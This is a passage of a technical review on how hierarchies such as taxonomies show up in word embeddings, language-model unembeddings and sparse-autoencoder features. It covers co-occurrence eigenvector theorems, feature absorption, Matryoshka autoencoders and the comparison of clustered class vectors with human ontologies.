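We can therefore work out the shape of the embeddings from the pattern of co-occurrence. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) had already used this approach in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Nava and Wyart apply it to trees.

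### The two theorems

The theorems concern an idealised tree in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children and co-occurrence depends only on the distance between words, M*ᵢⱼ = f(dist(i, j)).

By the first theorem, one can choose the eigenvectors so that each is either a level eigenvector or a split eigenvector. A level eigenvector gives the same number to all words at the same depth. A split eigenvector belongs to a single branching point. It gives opposite numbers to the two branches below that point and zero to all other words. Those other words get zero by symmetry, because each is equally far from matching words in the two branches, whose contributions to it cancel.

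The second theorem puts these eigenvectors in order, assuming that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a level eigenvector whose entries all have the same sign. At each branching point, the leading split eigenvector is positive on the whole of one branch and negative on the whole of the other. If λ⁽ʰ⁾ is the largest eigenvalue for a split with h levels of words below it, then

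λ⁽ᴸ⁾ ≥ λ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ ≥ … ≥ λ⁽¹⁾,

where L is the depth of the whole tree. Broad splits therefore come before fine ones. The proof is short. The matrix that determines λ⁽ʰ⁾ is the upper-left corner of the matrix that determines λ⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾, and adding a row and a matching column to a symmetric matrix cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

Both results extend to trees with three or more children at every branching point. They hold only approximately for irregular trees, which include nearly all of WordNet.

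### Seven words

Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Nava and Wyart fitted an exponential curve to the average co-occurrence of words on Wikipedia:

f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d).

| Distance | Example | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 |
| 2 | bird and fish, bird and organism | 0.166 |
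| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 |

Let v be the vector that separates "bird" from "fish", with 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other five words. Multiplying v by the matrix gives "bird" the value f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 and "fish" the value −1.80. Each of the other words is equally far from both, so it gets 0. The result is 1.80 times v, so v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The vector that separates "flower" from "tree" in the same way has the same eigenvalue.

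**Plants against animals.** By symmetry, this eigenvector gives some number a to "plant" and −a to "animal", b to "flower" and "tree", −b to "bird" and "fish", and 0 to "organism". After multiplication, the values for "plant" and "flower" are

plant: a[f(0) − f(2)] + 2b[f(1) − f(3)] = 1.801a + 1.047b,

flower: a[f(1) − f(3)] + b[f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] = 0.524a + 2.105b.

These must equal λa and λb, which requires

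(1.801 − λ)(2.105 − λ) = 1.047 × 0.524.

The solutions are λ = 2.71 and λ = 1.20. For the larger one, a is about 1.15 times b, so "plant", "flower" and "tree" all lie on one side and the animals on the other, as the theorem requires.

Solving for the level eigenvectors in the same way completes the list.

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (all seven words have the same sign) |
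| 2.71 | plant, flower, tree from animal, bird, fish |
| 1.80 (twice) | bird from fish; flower from tree |
| 1.73 | organism from the four most specific words |
| 1.20 | plant, bird, fish from animal, flower, tree |
| 1.06 | plant and animal from the other five |

An embedding with two dimensions would separate plants from animals but give "bird" and "fish" the same vector. Adding two more dimensions would also separate "bird" from "fish".

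The bird-fish split does not reflect the shape of the tree. The value f(0), which describes how often a word appears near itself, adds 1.967 to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Without it, the plant-animal split would have an eigenvalue of 0.74 and the bird-fish split one of −0.17. A direction separates "bird" from "fish" because they are different words, and the same would be true of any two words. Only splits with at least two levels below them reflect the shape of the tree, and this example has just one such split.

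### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Nava and Wyart counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma-2B and whose main sense was clear enough to match to one WordNet entry. They approximated word2vec's embeddings directly from the 2,048 leading eigenvectors instead of training the model, and chose that number to match the size of Gemma's vectors.

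They took trees of 15 words from WordNet, with two children at each branching point and three levels below the top. Only 21 words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough descendants to head such a tree. They sampled up to 5,000 trees for each of these words, then compared the eigenvectors predicted by f with those of the matrix of dot products between the actual word vectors.

Comparing eigenvectors one at a time would be misleading, because splits with equal eigenvalues can mix. Any combination of the bird-fish and flower-tree eigenvectors is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The test therefore compares the spaces that the first k eigenvectors span:

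g(k) = (1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²,

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the first k observed and predicted eigenvectors, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. The score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 if one of them is random. Adding up g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15 gives a single number for each tree, which is 0 on average for random vectors and 7 for a perfect match.

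One baseline shuffled the vectors among all the words in the vocabulary. The other shuffled them only among the 15 words of each tree, which is a stricter control because it keeps every similarity between the vectors and changes only their places in the tree. The embeddings built from Wikipedia and Gemma's unembeddings both scored well above both baselines. This held with or without whitening, and also with a power law in place of the exponential curve. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 words could serve as the root, and most of the resulting trees still scored above the stricter baseline.

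Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B a single word as a prompt and took the activation from the middle layer. The match with the predicted tree was better than the baselines but far weaker than for the unembeddings. They tried only one layer and one prompt per model, so a better choice might raise the score. The theory also leaves out words with several common senses, which a language model has to tell apart by context.

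Nava and Wyart computed embeddings from the curve f and the distances in WordNet, then applied Park and colleagues' right-angle test to them. The embeddings passed, though the right angles were not exact and the results varied more than Gemma's did. Because the distances came from WordNet, the test is not evidence about real text. It does show that distances in a tree, which are the same in both directions, are enough to produce the right angles.

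### Broad distinctions first

An older theory reaches a similar conclusion about learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as flying. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, which allowed them to solve its training exactly. The table of items and properties breaks down into distinctions, such as animals against plants, each with a strength s (a singular value, which plays the part of an eigenvalue for a table that isn't symmetric). The time the network takes to learn a distinction is

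t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the pace of training and ε is the small value from which the weights start. If properties pass down a family tree with occasional changes, broad distinctions are stronger, so the network learns them first. In between, it makes characteristic errors. Once it has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly goes up, and it comes down again later.

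Karkada and colleagues derived nearly the same formula for their approximation of word2vec, with the eigenvalues of M* in place of s. If the seven words above were the whole vocabulary, the bird-fish split would take about one and a half times as long to learn as the plant-animal split. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also learn broad distinctions before finer ones. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a small transformer on sentences that describe an organism and then name it. The model could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, only between the 40th and 200th passes.

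In Saxe and colleagues' network, the tree comes from properties that related items share. The items are all at the bottom of the tree, so "bird" is never an input. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the tree comes from text, and "bird" is a word like any other. Neither theory includes a component for handling hierarchy, so learning coarse distinctions before fine ones is not evidence that a network has one.

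### What symmetric counts leave out

Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry in language models "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". Their results support this, but not the stronger claim that language models have no such mechanism. The symmetry of co-occurrence is a good reason not to make that claim.

Symmetric counts don't show which of two classes contains the other, and in this theory they don't always distinguish an ancestor from a sibling. Every bird is an organism and no bird is a fish, but in the seven-word example "bird" has the same dot product, 0.166, with "organism" and "fish", because both are two links away from it.

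The whole tree doesn't determine the direction either. If the same tree were rooted at "animal", the children of "animal" would be "organism", "bird" and "fish", and "plant" would be a child of "organism". Every organism would then be an animal. The distances between the words would be unchanged, so M* and all the embeddings would be too.

For the vectors of the words themselves, the dot product animal · (bird − animal) is 0.572 − 1.967 = −1.39, whereas a right angle would give zero. Swapping "bird" and "animal" gives the same value. The right angle appears only when researchers estimate a vector for each class from WordNet's list of everything that falls under it, and the hierarchy is already in those lists.

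Real text is less regular than the model. General words appear in different contexts from specific ones, so actual embeddings may contain clues about which words name categories, like those that Levy and colleagues' classifiers picked up. A system that combined such clues with closeness could often predict the direction of a subclass relation correctly without representing the relation itself.

But language models have access to more than symmetric counts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe next-word prediction with a table whose rows are words and whose columns are contexts. "An owl is a" and "A bird is a" are different columns, and "bird" commonly follows the first while "owl" rarely follows the second. Training therefore rewards a model for learning that owls are birds and not the reverse. The model may store this direction in the layers that process the context, where Nava and Wyart's prediction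 fits poorly, and not in the unembedding, where the prediction fits well.

So the tree shape of the unembeddings should no longer count as evidence that a model represents the subclass relation, and it isn't evidence that it doesn't. High scores on taxonomy questions are also inconclusive. In Tan and colleagues' tests, all four options came from the same level of the taxonomy, so a model could choose the right family for an owl by picking the name most closely associated with owls. Diera and Scherp's test with swapped words is more relevant because a model can't pass it using word association alone, although it could pass using clues about category words.

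### Evidence that would separate the two

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed data to find out where the geometry comes from. The embeddings of the months form a circle in calendar order, and the circle remained after they deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia matrix. Many other words vary with the season ("ski" appears with December more than with August), and a handful of them were enough to restore the order.

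The same would probably happen with taxonomies. If one removed every sentence that mentions both "owl" and "bird", words such as "nest" and "feathers" would still place owls near other birds. Training a language model on such a corpus would show whether the model could still correctly answer that owls are birds. If its answers got worse while the geometry stayed the same, the answers would have to depend on something the geometry doesn't contain. Nava and Wyart did not run this experiment.

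A sharper version would reverse the subclass relation instead of removing it. One could train two small models on the same text, but swap the class names in every sentence of the second corpus that states a subclass relation, so that "an owl is a bird" becomes "a bird is an owl". The co-occurrence counts for these pairs would stay the same and the other counts would barely change, so the theory predicts almost the same embeddings for both models. If the models then gave opposite answers about which class contains the other, they would have learned the direction of the relation from word order.

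Invented properties offer a test that works on finished models. In Saxe and colleagues' network, a new property spreads by similarity. If item i has the property, the network predicts it for item j with strength

(hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's internal vectors for the two items. Applied to the seven-word embeddings, this gives 0.572/1.967, or 0.29, from "animal" to "bird", and also 0.29 from "bird" to "animal". Under the subclass relation, by contrast, properties pass only downwards. Suppose a researcher tells a model that all animals, or all birds, have a made-up enzyme. If the model extends the fact fully from animals to birds but only weakly from birds to animals, it is not relying on similarity alone.

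Even that result could come from a rule of thumb, such as extending facts from general words to nearby specific ones. To catch this, the test needs classes that are close but not nested. "Mammal" is a broader term than "owl" and the two are near each other in the taxonomy, but a fact about all mammals implies nothing about owls. If the model also gets these cases right, the next step would be to intervene on the parent class it assigns to owls and see whether the inherited enzyme changes too.

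## Whether learned features fire as parents and children

Unlike the probes, edits and angle tests described so far, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to list classes in advance. It is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. If one feature responds to birds and another to owls, the bird feature should be active whenever the owl feature is, because owls are a subclass of birds. Often it isn't, partly because of how researchers train the autoencoder.

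### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes an activation x from the model, computes a list of feature values f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature "fires" on an input if its value is above zero. Each feature's column in the decoder matrix W₂ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. There are usually several times more features than numbers in x, for example 6,144 features for an activation of 768 numbers.

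Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on each input, in the hope that the few that fire will each have a clear meaning. Top-k autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

### Why the general feature stops firing

Suppose a model represents a robin by a vector B, for what all birds share, and an owl by B + O, where O is for what sets owls apart. Let B and O have length 1 and be at right angles, as Park and colleagues predicted for a parent and its refinement. An autoencoder with two features can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in two ways.

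| | Decoder direction of owl feature | Features that fire on a robin | Features that fire on an owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | O | bird | bird, owl |
| With absorption | B + O | bird | owl |

If 10 of 100 pictures show owls, 40 show other birds and 50 show no bird, then without absorption the bird feature fires 50 times and the owl feature 10 times, for a total of 60. With absorption, the bird feature fires for every bird except owls, so the total falls to 50. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

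This failure is called feature absorption, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave it its name. They prove a more general version of the example. Let the bird feature's encoder direction be B − δO and the owl feature's decoder direction be O + δB, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average penalty is

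p(owl)(2 − δ) + p(other bird),

which falls steadily as δ rises.

Chanin and colleagues first noticed the problem in features related to spelling. In one autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with a linear probe for initial S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does when it fires. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore still had and used the information about the first letter, even though the feature that seemed to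 represent it was inactive.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders that had more features or were sparser. An autoencoder with more features can have more specific ones, like "short", and each of these can fire in place of a general feature on some inputs.

One of their simulations shows that absorption doesn't require a true subclass relation. When the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature fired at about two thirds of its normal strength whenever both were present. A gap in a feature is therefore evidence that two things often occur together, as owls and branches do, but not that one is a kind of the other.

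### Designs that try to keep the parent active

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries of features at once. In the version that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the input by themselves, so must the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the smallest dictionary has a bird feature but no owl feature, the bird feature has to fire on owls, because no other feature in that dictionary can take its place.

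On the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B, nesting the dictionaries lowered the absorption rate to 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an equally sparse standard autoencoder. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. A second Matryoshka design keeps one dictionary and nests the sparsity limits instead, so the same features must reconstruct the input with 64 of them active, with 128 active, and so on.

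*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the hierarchy into the network. Each top-level feature has its own small autoencoder of child features, which runs only if the parent fires, so a child can't be active without its parent. In Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder and had less absorption on the first-letter task. But it allows only two levels and one active child per parent, so an input that involves both an owl and a robin could activate only one child of a "bird" feature. The children are also not always subclasses. For example, a marriage feature has a child for divorce, and a Bay Area feature has a child for Stanford.

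In matching pursuit, the autoencoder selects the feature that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. This gives accurate reconstructions but makes parent features less likely to be active alongside their children. If the first feature selected for an owl has the direction B + O, subtracting its contribution leaves nothing for the bird feature to explain.

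### What a hierarchy of features should do

Until recently, each design came with its own tests, mostly on a few chosen examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements and tested six designs against them. Three concern meaning: each feature should be interpretable, a child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other.

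The other four concern what fires when. Write a_p(x) and a_c(x) for the values of a parent and child feature on input x.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Activation implication: an active child comes with an active parent | P(a_p > 0 given a_c > 0) |
| Activation dominance: the parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_p ≥ a_c given that both fire) |
| Frequent refinement: an active parent usually has an active child | P(some child fires given a_p > 0) |
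| Conditional correlation: parent and children get stronger together | ρ(a_p, largest a_c), over inputs where some child fires |

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two values always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

Activation implication is the subclass relation applied to features. If the owl feature fully absorbed owls, the score would be 0. The other three requirements are more debatable. A picture can clearly show an egg without clearly showing a chicken's egg, so a specific feature may reasonably be stronger than a general one. Grandien and colleagues accept such exceptions and expect the requirement to hold only on average. Dominance also depends on different features having comparable scales.

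They also use "parent" broadly. In their running example, tennis is the parent of tennis racket, although a racket is not a kind of tennis. The scores therefore measure whether features behave like a general topic and a more specific one, and a class and its subclass are one example of such a pair.

### Six designs on three image encoders

Grandien and colleagues trained the six autoencoders on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions), and Gemma-4 E2B (a multimodal language model). Only the explicit hierarchy comes with links between its features. For the other designs, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, then removed redundant links and features that were probably noise.

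Activation implication is therefore high by construction. If the owl feature has fully absorbed the bird feature, the two are never linked, so the scores leave them out. This makes the number of features in a hierarchy more informative than the implication score. The table gives this number for CLIP, along with the share of variance that each design failed to reconstruct. Each autoencoder had about 6,140 features.

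| Design | Variance missed, CLIP | Variance missed, DINOv2 | Features in hierarchy | Features at third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 11.0% | 20.3% | 2,120 | 80 |
| Separate groups of features | 13.6% | 30.4% | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 22.2% | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 23.2% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 14.2% | 0 | 0 |
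| Explicit hierarchy | 11.5% | 26.5% | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies have essentially two levels. Parents and children make sense even in the standard autoencoder, which has no mechanism for hierarchy. Its children are mostly more specific than their parents and resemble each other. But its parents rarely fire together with any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children are poorly matched.

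Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction but no hierarchy at all on CLIP. In the explicit hierarchy, parents and children fire together because the architecture forces them to, but most child features have no clear meaning. For example, one parent feature responds to kitchens and living rooms, and its children have no evident connection with either. This contradicts the good results first reported for the design, but those came from text and used up to 16,000 parent features, while the version for images had 361.

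The nested-sparsity Matryoshka did best overall and was the only design with a substantial third level. Some of that depth may be duplication, since near-copies of a feature, such as two for "owl", don't add a level to a taxonomy. About 1,700 of its features on CLIP have a sibling that fires on more than half of the inputs on which either fires.

### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also identify a form of absorption that a count of active features would miss. Parent and child both fire, but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. They call this soft absorption and the previously known form hard absorption.

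The two-feature example shows how it can arise. Suppose an image has strength 1 in the bird direction and strength s in the owl direction, so x = B + sO. With partial absorption, the bird feature has the value

(B − δO) · (B + sO) = 1 − δs,

or zero if this is negative. If δ is 0.5, the value is 0.75 for a faintly owlish bird (s = 0.5), 0.5 for an ordinary owl (s = 1) and 0.25 for an unmistakable one (s = 1.5). At s = 2 the bird feature stops firing and the absorption becomes hard. The evidence that the image shows a bird is the same throughout.

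Chanin and colleagues had seen something similar in simulations where the strength of the general feature varied. The specific feature adds a fixed proportion of the general direction. When this is too little, the general feature fires weakly to make up the difference.

In the six-design study, soft absorption remained common in the Matryoshka designs, which reduce hard absorption, and in the explicit hierarchy, which rules out hard absorption between linked features. Soft absorption is not universal, and the average correlation between parents and children was positive in every design with a hierarchy to score, but each of these designs had many groups in which it was negative. In those groups, reading the strength of a "bird" feature as the model's confidence that a bird is present could be badly misleading.

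### Pools, angels and eggs

Some of the learned groupings are easy to interpret but wrong as taxonomies. In the nested-sparsity autoencoder on CLIP, a parent feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Billiard tables and swimming pools don't look much alike, but they share a word, and CLIP learned from captions. A "bird" feature has many kinds of bird as children, along with angels, probably because angels have wings and feathers. Below the "bird" feature, a "chicken" feature has children for roosters, hens and eggs.

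The 90% test passes links from chicken to roosters and hens, which are subclasses of chicken, but it also passes links from chicken to eggs and from bird to angels, which are not subclass relations. The test measures inclusion in a set of pictures, so accidental groupings can also pass. Smith and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in definitions based on implication alone. Grandien and colleagues report one failure in which a feature for birds in flight against open sky has child features for plants and for pictures of the moon.

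### DINOv2 and the ImageNet taxonomy

A taxonomy made by people gives a stricter comparison. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the lowest common ancestor of those classes in WordNet. They then computed

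coverage = (classes on which the feature fires) / (all ImageNet classes under that ancestor).

A bird feature that misses owls would have a coverage below 1. At layer 24, for example, one feature fires on seven of the 59 bird classes, so its coverage is 0.119. Ninety features at layer 36 fire on more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1. They correspond to groups such as sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships.

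These 90 features show that an autoencoder can find a general feature with no missing classes. But they make up less than 1% of the dictionary, and the study has no baseline for how many would appear by chance. Full coverage is easy when a group is small. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, so any feature that fires on only those two classes gets a perfect score, whether it represents whales or large grey shapes in water. Olson and colleagues also don't say how many of a class's pictures a feature must fire on, so a feature could miss many whale pictures and still cover the class. In their discussion, they attribute the better alignment to early layers, but their results show it in later ones.

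### Placing human concepts among the features

The largest comparison uses text. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for 1,628 human concepts in each of 36 autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They treated every concept and every feature as a set of tokens, and ordered the sets in a lattice, which records which sets contain which. A concept's node is the feature that fires on the fewest tokens overall, among those that fire on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. A concept has no node if no feature reaches 70%, or if the chosen feature fires on more than half of all tokens.

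In the main result, only 0.8% of nested pairs of concepts have nested nodes, but most of this apparent failure to respect hierarchy has other explanations. All but 47 of the concepts concern spelling, such as "starts with st", which is nested in "starts with s". The nodes of a pair can also fail to nest in several ways, as the table shows.

| Outcome | All pairs | Two-letter prefix in letter | Random part of letter | Word list in group | Random part of group |
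|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Same node | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% | 20.7% | 79.0% |
| Neither contains the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% | 59.8% | 13.4% |
| Broader concept has no node | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

(In the few remaining cases, the narrower concept's node contains the broader one's.)

When two concepts share a node, the autoencoder has no separate feature for the narrower one. Tokens that start with "wa" activate the feature for W, as they should. A random part of a letter's tokens almost never has a nested node either, since there is no reason for it to have its own feature. The random controls should therefore be compared on the row in which neither node contains the other, and there the difference is real, at 27% against 1.4% for prefixes.

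Even then, the parent feature usually fires. The feature for a letter typically responds to that letter as the first or second character of a token, so tokens that start with "tw" activate features for both T and W. In one of the autoencoders, the W feature is the smaller of the two, so it becomes the node for "tw". When the broader concept has a node, that node still covers the narrower concept in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. Activation implication therefore mostly holds, but the hierarchy differs from the human one because a prefix has two parents instead of one.

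The word lists are closer to the subclass relation. They include weekdays and months, which belong to the group "time". In 60% of cases neither node contained the other, compared with 13% for random parts of the groups. This is the study's most relevant result for taxonomies, but it rests on only 11 pairs of concepts, each tested in 36 autoencoders.

Zhang and colleagues got better results in the other direction, starting from the features. For each feature, they looked for the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens. When that broader feature fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the 40 pairs they tested passed as "a kind of" relations. For instance, features for Reuters and CNN fall under one for news media. When the broader feature fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed, and 87% of the narrower features fall under a feature this broad. So some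 features form recognisable subclass pairs, but inclusion alone is a poor guide to which ones.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that absorption is a child feature taking over from its parent. Of 7,067 features that had absorbed a letter in this way, none was contained in the letter's main feature. This follows partly from the definition, since a feature counts as absorbing only if it fires on tokens that the main feature misses. But about half of the tokens these features fire on don't start with the letter, which is stronger evidence. For example, one feature that takes over many S tokens, such as "stasis", responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding", so it overlaps with "starts with S" but isn't a special case of it.

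### Does the violation belong to the model or the autoencoder?

An inactive bird feature could mean that the model fails to represent owls as birds, or only that the autoencoder describes the model badly. Changing the autoencoder while holding the model fixed can help tell which. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a letter's main feature fired when a more specific feature did, in three autoencoders that differed only in how many features could be active at once. The main feature fired 41% of the time with 40 active features, 91% with 160, and 99% with 640. Gemma-2-2B's activations were the same in all three cases, so the low figure reflects the autoencoder's sparsity.

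Increasing the number of active features only partly solves the problem. With 640 active features, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens of about nine different letters. A feature that fires on nearly everything will satisfy activation implication for any child.

The other way is to hold the autoencoder designs fixed and change the model. CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 learned from different data with different objectives, yet the six designs had much the same strengths and weaknesses on all three. Grandien and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the difficulty comes from how autoencoders are trained. That explanation fits the two-feature example, where the bird feature stops firing even though the representation of owls and birds is ideal.

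The stability is limited evidence, because a flaw shared by all three models would also produce it. The hierarchies also differed in size, with 2,120 features for the standard autoencoder on CLIP and only 833 on DINOv2. Some violations clearly originate in the model. A sparsity penalty would not put billiards and swimming pools under the same parent unless CLIP already represented them as similar. Finding the same grouping by clustering CLIP's class embeddings directly, without an autoencoder, would confirm this.

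In Gemma-2-2B, the main features for B and M miss many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-" and "me-", and other features rarely encode the letter instead. Among the verbs whose first letter a linear probe could still identify, Zhang and colleagues found absorption in only 1 of 84 cases for B and 6 of 243 for M. They conclude that the model itself encodes the first letter of these words weakly, so a better autoencoder alone would not fix these gaps.

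## Comparing a model's own groupings with human ontologies

Schwalbe and colleagues cluster the class vectors of image-text encoders without an autoencoder and compare the resulting trees with human ontologies. They supply only the most specific classes and derive the broader groupings from the model's vectors, whereas HCA and most probes start from a human taxonomy and test whether the model's representations match it.

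### From class vectors to a tree

They first average the embeddings of each class's training images to get one vector per class, called the centroid. They can also build this vector from written descriptions of the class, or average the image and text vectors.

Next they apply agglomerative clustering, which starts with every class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two vectors is one minus their cosine similarity, and the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs with one member from each group. Every merge adds an inner node, so ten classes always give a binary tree with nine inner nodes.

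Finally, they name the inner nodes. Each inner node's vector is the mean of its two children's vectors, scaled to length 1. The researchers compare these vectors with the embeddings of WordNet entries and choose the set of names that minimises the total distance without using any name twice.

In Schwalbe and colleagues' running example, SigLIP's image embeddings group bird with deer. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. The naming step labels the pair "avifaunal", an adjective for the birds of a region. Photographs of birds and deer often share a background of grass and trees, which may be why the embeddings group them. Schwalbe and colleagues list background bias as a problem for future work.

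Agglomerative clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, including random ones, so a branch in an extracted tree is weak evidence that the model treats its members as a class. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) applied a different algorithm, HDBSCAN, to two well-known sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. HDBSCAN forms clusters only where points are dense and treats the rest as noise, so it can find no clusters at all. With a minimum cluster size of 100, it classed every word in GloVe as noise. With a minimum of 50, most clusters reflected document formats, such as athletes listed together in box scores, and no cluster corresponded to animals, colours or body parts. Animal words may still be closer to each other than to other words, even without forming a cluster of their own.

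### Scoring a tree by hand

Schwalbe and colleagues use two scores. The first, hierarchical consistency, looks at one edge at a time. For a node u in the extracted tree, let ρ(u) be the lowest common ancestor, in the human ontology, of all the leaves below u. For an edge from u down to v, let δ be the number of steps down from ρ(u) to ρ(v). The edge scores

S(u → v) = min(1, 2/δ),

or 0 if the ontology has no downward path between them. Skipping one level costs nothing, while an edge that spans four steps scores 1/2. The tree's score is the average over its edges.

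The second score is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of node deletions, node insertions and leaf renamings that turns one tree into the other. Dividing it by the number of operations needed to delete one whole tree and build the other gives a number between 0 and 1.

In an example ontology, "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish", with owl and robin under bird and trout and salmon under fish. One model might group the four animals this way, while another might pair owl with trout and robin with salmon.

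| Model's groups | Edge scores | Consistency | Edits needed | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (owl, robin), (trout, salmon) | all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (owl, trout), (robin, salmon) | all 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

The second tree groups these animals as wrongly as a balanced tree can, but its consistency score is perfect. The lowest common ancestor of owl and trout is "animal", so the edge from the root to that pair has δ = 0, which scores 1. The edge from the pair to "owl" has δ = 2, which also scores 1.

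Larger trees have the same problem. Every leaf below v is also below u, so if each class in the ontology has one parent, ρ(u) can't be lower than ρ(v), and a downward path always exists. (Schwalbe and colleagues give an edge from "canine" to "equine" as an example that scores 0, which follows from the names of the nodes but not from the formula.) The score therefore mainly penalises long jumps. If the ontology had two more levels between "bird" and "owl", and likewise for the other three animals, the correct tree would score 0.78 and the wrong one 0.67.

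The edit distance does separate the two trees, but it penalises ontologies that put many classes directly under one parent. An ontology with four birds directly under "bird" has five nodes, while any binary tree with four leaves has seven. Turning the binary tree into the ontology takes at least two deletions, so the distance is at least 2/12, or 0.17. That is worse than the score for the tree that pairs owl with trout, even though the binary tree may not contradict the ontology. For ten classes under one parent, the minimum is 8/30, or 0.27.

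The distance also needs a baseline for trees of the same size. Schwalbe and colleagues found that random binary trees are about 0.35 apart when they have very few leaves, and about 0.54 apart with 1,000.

### Thirteen encoders and three ontologies

They tested nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and two similar encoders, ALIGN and FLAVA. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the CUB bird dataset. The human ontologies were SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO, which all cover general knowledge.

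The table compares class vectors built from images with those built from text, with results averaged over the 13 encoders. Accuracy is the share of test pictures whose nearest class vector is the right one. The last column gives the accuracy of classifying through the extracted tree, as a percentage of that direct accuracy. Tree classification starts at the root and moves at each node to whichever of the two children is closer to the picture.

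| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy, image / text | Consistency with YAGO, image / text | Accuracy kept by the tree, image / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 88% / 83% | 0.708 / 0.710 | 97% / 88% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 66% / 56% | 0.713 / 0.757 | 61% / 36% |
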